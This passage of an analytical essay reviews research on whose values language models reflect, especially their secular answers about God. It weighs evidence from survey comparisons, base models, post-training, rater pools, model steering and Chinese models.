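In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave World Values Survey questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared the model with 94,278 people in 65 nations. Over 262 survey variables, it was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. On the ten-question map that Tao and colleagues used, the United States was not among the nearest countries for any model, so the *Which Humans?* result is more favorable to the national-American hypothesis. But the 262 variables cover many more subjects than the map does, so religion has less influence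 on the result.

Atari and colleagues calculated how closely the model's answers followed the average answers of each nation's people. This resemblance weakened as cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations for which other researchers had estimated that distance. This correlation is the study's main statistic, and it is often taken to show that the model answers like an American.

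A model that answered exactly like Swedes would probably show a similar correlation. Countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan, which were among the furthest from the model, are culturally distant from both Sweden and America. The correlation therefore can't show whether the model answers more like Americans or more like Swedes.

In the same study, resemblance correlated more strongly with development than with distance from America, at 0.85 for both the United Nations' Human Development Index and income per person (on a logarithmic scale). Either measure accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in resemblance, compared with 49 percent for distance from America. These figures aren't strictly comparable if they cover different sets of nations. Still, they suggest that the model resembles people in rich, developed countries generally, which fits the educated-secular hypothesis at least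 as well as the American one.

The country whose people the model most resembled also changed with the task. When Atari and colleagues asked the model which two of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", belong together, its choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This test measures a style of thinking rather than values, but the result is a reason not to read too much into which country ranks closest.

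The model in that study is now old. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that Atari's team repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and found largely the same results.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, used a smaller set of questions that is better suited to separating countries. It contains 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen mainly because nations disagree about them, and ten of these concern religion and related values, such as belief in God and whether science or religion should prevail when they conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 gave usable answers to 52 of the 55, and Pourdavood correlated them with the average answers in each country:

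| Country | Correlation with Claude | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.861 | 0.769 to 0.918 |
| Netherlands | 0.846 | 0.745 to 0.909 |
| New Zealand | 0.844 | 0.742 to 0.908 |
| United States (14th) | 0.769 | 0.627 to 0.861 |

With so few questions, the intervals are wide and overlap considerably, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Taken at face value, the table is evidence against the national-American hypothesis, which predicts that the United States will come first. The table is more consistent with the European survey, in which people in Scandinavia and central Europe were closest to the models.

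Claude's answers correlate highly with Germany's, but correlation doesn't measure how extreme answers are, so Claude may not answer like the average German. On most of the questions, its answer was outside the range of the countries' averages. As with The Economist's map, we would expect this of a model that answered like one consistently liberal person.

Even a reliable ranking of countries would not rule out that models answer most like secular Americans. The American average combines liberals, whose views on God and morality are close to those of Swedes, with conservatives, who are much more religious. If Pourdavood had compared Claude with American liberals alone, their answers might have been closer to Claude's than the Germans' were.

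## Where do the secular answers come from?

A language model could pick up secular answers from the text it learned to predict, from post-training, or from the principles its developer wrote for it.

The educated-secular hypothesis requires that secular people influence the models at some point in this process. They might write much of the text, compose the example answers or rate the replies. Since the hypothesis isn't limited to Americans, it also has to explain how such people influence models made outside America.

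Under the national-American hypothesis, the text and ratings used in training reflect Americans as a whole. Something unrelated to anyone's outlook, such as training a model to say that it is only a machine, then turns a typical American's answers into secular ones. If this is right, base models should answer much like ordinary Americans, and the secular answers should appear only in post-training.

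### How religious is the English-language web?

No survey seems to have asked the people who write web pages about their religion, so the evidence is indirect. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report that 93 percent of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was in English and 1.8 percent in French. In 2020 and 2021, about 98 percent of people in Northern Europe were online, compared with 29 percent in Africa. Many of the world's most religious people therefore wrote very little of the text models learned from. But these figures don't separate Americans from Britons, or from Swedes who post in English, and they don't show which Americans write the most.

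In Pew's study, 29 percent of Americans have no religion. If Americans wrote all the text, this group would have to write about 2.5 times as much per person as everyone else to produce half of it. Atheists and agnostics, who make up 11 percent of Americans, would have to write about eight times as much. That is possible, since a few people can write most of a website, but nobody has measured how much each group writes.

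A group can also write a lot but say little about God. Many people without a religion never mention the subject, while believers publish sermons, prayers and Bible commentaries. The text about God could therefore be more devout than the views of the average person who writes online.

There is better evidence that training text can influence the outlook a model expresses. Why Evolution Is True quotes The Economist's account of a study by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models politically charged questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the regime. Something similar may happen with religion, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi. But the models' French replies didn't similarly match French opinion, so the views of a language's speakers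 can't be the whole explanation.

### A model from before 1931

Talkie, the model that rated God as extremely important in The Economist's survey, offers a more direct test of how training text affects a model's answers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. In the same survey, Talkie answered that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and its answers showed a stronger belief in law and order than those of any leading model.

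The obvious explanation for Talkie's more religious answers is that its training text comes from a more religious age. A simple version of the educated-secular hypothesis, in which educated authors are enough to make a model secular, predicts that Talkie would be secular too. The people who wrote books, scientific papers and patents before 1931 were probably better educated, relative to the public of their day, than people who post on the web are now. If the obvious explanation is right, the period in which they wrote seems to matter more than their schooling.

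But Talkie's post-training was also unusual. Its developers avoided ready-made examples of how a modern assistant talks and took their first questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, none of which would teach a model to say that it is software. Nothing about answering as a proud British citizen would lead a model to deny that God matters in its life. A model trained on today's web might also profess a faith if its developers had post-trained it the same way.

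Talkie isn't entirely free of modern influence. The filters missed some later documents, so it can draw on information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its replies during post-training, and its final round of training used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this kind of training. Talkie still gave its answer about God despite these influences, which is some evidence that a modern model doesn't always pass on its outlook when it helps train another. The evidence is limited because Claude was grading how well Talkie followed instructions, not its opinions.

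The developers have also released the models needed for a better comparison. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's download page, Talkie's base model has a modern counterpart with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained on recent web text. Neither model has gone through post-training, so a difference in how they continue a passage about God would have to come from the training text. The Economist's result can't isolate the effect of the training text in this way.

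### Does a base model have an American accent?

Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-3 between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had done much to turn it into an assistant. The researchers, who between them had ties to ten countries, chose short texts whose values conflict with those of most Americans. They asked GPT-3 to summarise each text several times, then judged together whether the summaries kept the original values.

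| Text | Summaries that kept its values |
|---|---|
| Australia's principles of gun control | 4 of 6 |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's ideal of women | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 6 of 20 |
| A French government text on secularism | 1 of 12 |
| A United Nations convention on women's rights | 7 of 8 |

The clearest example of a model sounding American is in the summaries of the Australian text. The original describes gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. One summary warned that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns, called this "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to contact their representatives. This is an American conservative's argument that a secular professor in Boston would be unlikely to make, but it appeared in only one of six summaries.

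The text on secularism is closer to our subject. It presents the French principle of *laïcité*, the separation of religion from the state, as something that unites citizens and protects their freedom. Most of GPT-3's summaries turned it into a defence against Islam, and one included the claim that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France. Johnson and colleagues trace this framing to American arguments about culture and security since the attacks of September 11, 2001. It could just as well come from France, where politicians often argue about Islam when they argue about secularism. The summaries also don't show whether GPT-3 would have professed a belief in God.

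The method makes drift towards American views easy to find, because the researchers deliberately chose texts that most Americans would disagree with. Any summary that garbled such a text could end up looking more American. GPT-3 also badly distorted speeches by Malcolm X, an American, and by a Lithuanian president, so some of the drift may be poor summarising. Not all of the drift was conservative. The United Nations passage is about the right to decide how many children to have and when, but one summary of it contained the claim that "the right to an abortion is a human right".

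This weakly supports the idea that base models answer like Americans and assistants answer like secular people. Santurkar and colleagues found further support in OpenAI's models, whose answers shifted from Protestant views towards atheist ones between the base and tuned versions, but AI21's models showed no such reversal. It may be more accurate to say that a base model can produce the views of many kinds of American, including gun owners and feminists, and that post-training narrows the range.

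### Learning from example answers

Post-training usually has two steps. The model first learns to imitate example answers (fine-tuning), then learns to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer (preference training). *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each step changes a model's opinions.

They began with four base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, and saved copies as training went on. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. The drift on a topic is:

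drift = probability of a stance after training − its probability before training

Fine-tuning changed the models quickly, and the direction of the change depended on the training examples. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat raised its probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

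Preference training on a popular dataset then changed much less. On abortion, three different methods raised the probability of support by 0.05 to 0.11, with most of the increase coming from neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from. When they built pairs of replies with clearly different values, preference training could change a model's stance.

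The experiment included no questions about God, and it began after the models had learned from raw text, so it can't show how much they already leaned secular. But it shows how one model's habits can spread to others. The answers in WildChat are ChatGPT's, and Bhatia and colleagues think the models trained on them became neutral because ChatGPT was. A developer in any country who trains on such conversations may therefore end up with a model that answers like ChatGPT, even if none of the developer's staff are secular.

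*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* also points to post-training as a source of models' attitudes to religion. Different models treat the same religions differently, which, according to the paper, suggests that the training text isn't the only influence. However, companies don't all use the same text, so it could still explain some of the differences.

### Does denying a mind weaken belief?

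Post-training also teaches models to deny that they are conscious. Kim and colleagues suspected that this denial carries over to beliefs about souls, spirits and God, and tested this on their three small models, all released in 2024.

Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a particular behaviour, and then weaken or strengthen them. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues removed a pattern tied to refusing harmful requests. In a separate experiment, they added a pattern tied to claiming to be conscious. The table compares the results with Americans' answers, where the study has them. The first two rows use the scale from −1 to +1, on which a higher score means more belief.

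| Measure | Unmodified models | Refusal pattern removed | Consciousness pattern added | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life after death | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
| Supernatural beliefs (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | – |
| Machines have minds (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

On the afterlife and God, both changes moved the models' answers most or some of the way towards Americans' answers. This is the best evidence so far that the secular answers have a source other than secular people. If a model rejects an afterlife because it has learned to deny having a mind, its answer isn't evidence of whether its values came from Americans or from educated secular people.

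The last two rows make it hard to conclude that the changes revealed an ordinary American believer. The supernatural questions cover 13 items, including vampires, werewolves and the Loch Ness monster, and the models' belief in all of them rose. The unmodified models also agreed almost exactly with Americans about whether cars, computers and other machines have minds, and the changes moved the models' answers far from Americans'. The models became readier to believe in nearly everything, including God and an afterlife, which Americans also tend to believe in.

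A general tendency to say yes could produce much of this pattern. It probably isn't the only cause, because the models' ratings of human minds hardly changed. Those ratings were already high, though, at 7 out of 10. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that denying consciousness causes the lower belief.

Professed belief in God also changed unevenly across models. On a separate six-point scale, the average rose from 4.58 to 4.81 with the refusal pattern removed and to 5.01 with the consciousness pattern added. But neither change affected the smallest model, which scored 5.00 in all three conditions.

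The wording of the survey may also have affected the results. The instructions told the models they could choose a neutral option if they had any reservations. This could help explain why their average answer on God was so close to zero. It can't explain the answer on the afterlife, where the only options were "yes" and "no".

The study doesn't report how base models answer these questions, which is what we would most like to know. Removing one pattern from an assistant doesn't turn it back into a base model, because it keeps everything else it learned in post-training. Even if the explanation is right for God and the afterlife, it doesn't obviously apply to abortion or same-sex marriage, where answers have little to do with whether machines or spirits have minds.

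### The people who rate answers

Why Evolution Is True attributes the models' liberal lean to the "academic types" who make and train them. This is a common view, but companies publish little about the people who rate their models' replies. For one early OpenAI dataset, 77 percent of the raters were white and 74 percent were American citizens, according to Johnson and colleagues. These figures fit either hypothesis because they don't show whether the American raters were religious.

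The datasets that outside researchers can examine don't settle the matter either:

- Anthropic's early public dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, or almost 1,500 each, so a handful of individuals could have influenced it noticeably.
- PRISM, an academic dataset, drew on 1,500 people, and includes samples from the United States and Britain balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.
- Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, includes samples balanced in the same way for each of its five countries. It paid raters partly according to their level of education.

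None of these samples was balanced by religion. Even if we knew that most raters had degrees, we would know little about their faith. Johnson and colleagues note that some companies have used low-cost raters in Nigeria. Nigerians are among the most religious people in the world, so if raters passed their faith on to models, the Nigerian raters should have made the answers more religious.

Raters can choose only from the replies they see, however, and that limit may matter more than their beliefs. For each everyday request in their study, Zhang and colleagues had models generate four replies independently, as is usual. On average, only 15 percent of these sets of four contained a traditional reply. A devout Baptist rating the other 85 percent would have to pick whichever secular or balanced reply seemed best.

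They then simulated a rater who always wanted the most traditional reply. A judge model picked that reply from each set of responses to PRISM requests, and the researchers trained other models on its choices. Training on ordinary sets of replies made the models hardly more traditional. When the researchers asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", many more of the sets offered a real choice. Models fine-tuned on those choices beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

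A company could therefore hire only devout raters and still end up with a secular model, so the raters' own secularism isn't needed to explain the result. The secular lean must already be in the models that write the replies. Those models have usually been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lean came from raw text or from example answers. It does show that the models can write traditional replies when a prompt calls for variety.

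### What the written principles leave out

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that set out how the companies' models should behave. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the 2025 Model Spec or the 2026 constitution. They conclude that nobody planned for models to leave religion out, and that this tendency emerged from other features of training.

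That is plausible, but the documents can't prove it. Companies don't publish everything they do in post-training, and a rule can affect answers about God without mentioning God. For example, a general instruction to stay balanced on disputed questions would lead a model to present several views of religion and endorse none of them.

Such a rule is a likely source of professional reserve, but it explains secular answers poorly. A model that followed it should be as reluctant to deny an afterlife as to affirm one, whereas the models that Kim and colleagues tested mostly answered "no". Written principles also can't directly explain secular answers from the models of companies that don't use these documents.

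A developer's choices can still affect how secular a model's answers are. Grok's position on The Economist's map is unusually traditional, so leading models don't all have to be in the secular corner, though it isn't clear whether xAI's choice of text, examples or instructions put Grok there.

### Why secular Chinese models prove less than they seem to

A model from Beijing and one from California could give the same secular answers without both reflecting an international class of educated, secular people, because China is itself a very secular country. In the survey data that Czolgowski and Iyasele used, Chinese people attached far less importance to God than Americans did. A Chinese model that called God unimportant might therefore be answering like the Chinese public.

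Questions about sex and the family can separate these explanations, because Chinese people combine secularism with fairly conservative views on both. A model that reflected their views would rate God as unimportant, and would rate homosexuality and abortion as less justifiable than Americans do. But in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. According to Tunguz, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are next to each other on The Economist's map, further towards self-expression than any other models.

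Qwen3, a Chinese model, mostly rated God's importance close to the American average rather than the Chinese one, even when it answered as Chinese people. So the Chinese public is an unlikely source of these models' values, whether or not their answers about God are secular.

Shared training material is a better explanation. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related because they all learn from the web, either directly or through text written by other models. A Chinese company that trains its model on English web pages, or on answers from American assistants, could give it a liberal and secular outlook even if nobody at the company holds those views. This would fit the educated-secular hypothesis if secular people wrote a large share of the material, or the national-American hypothesis if the material reflected Americans in general and the secular answers came from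 training that teaches a model it is a machine, which Chinese developers could also have copied.

If American and Chinese models learned from the same text and examples, that shared source could explain why both give secular answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of people who had never met.
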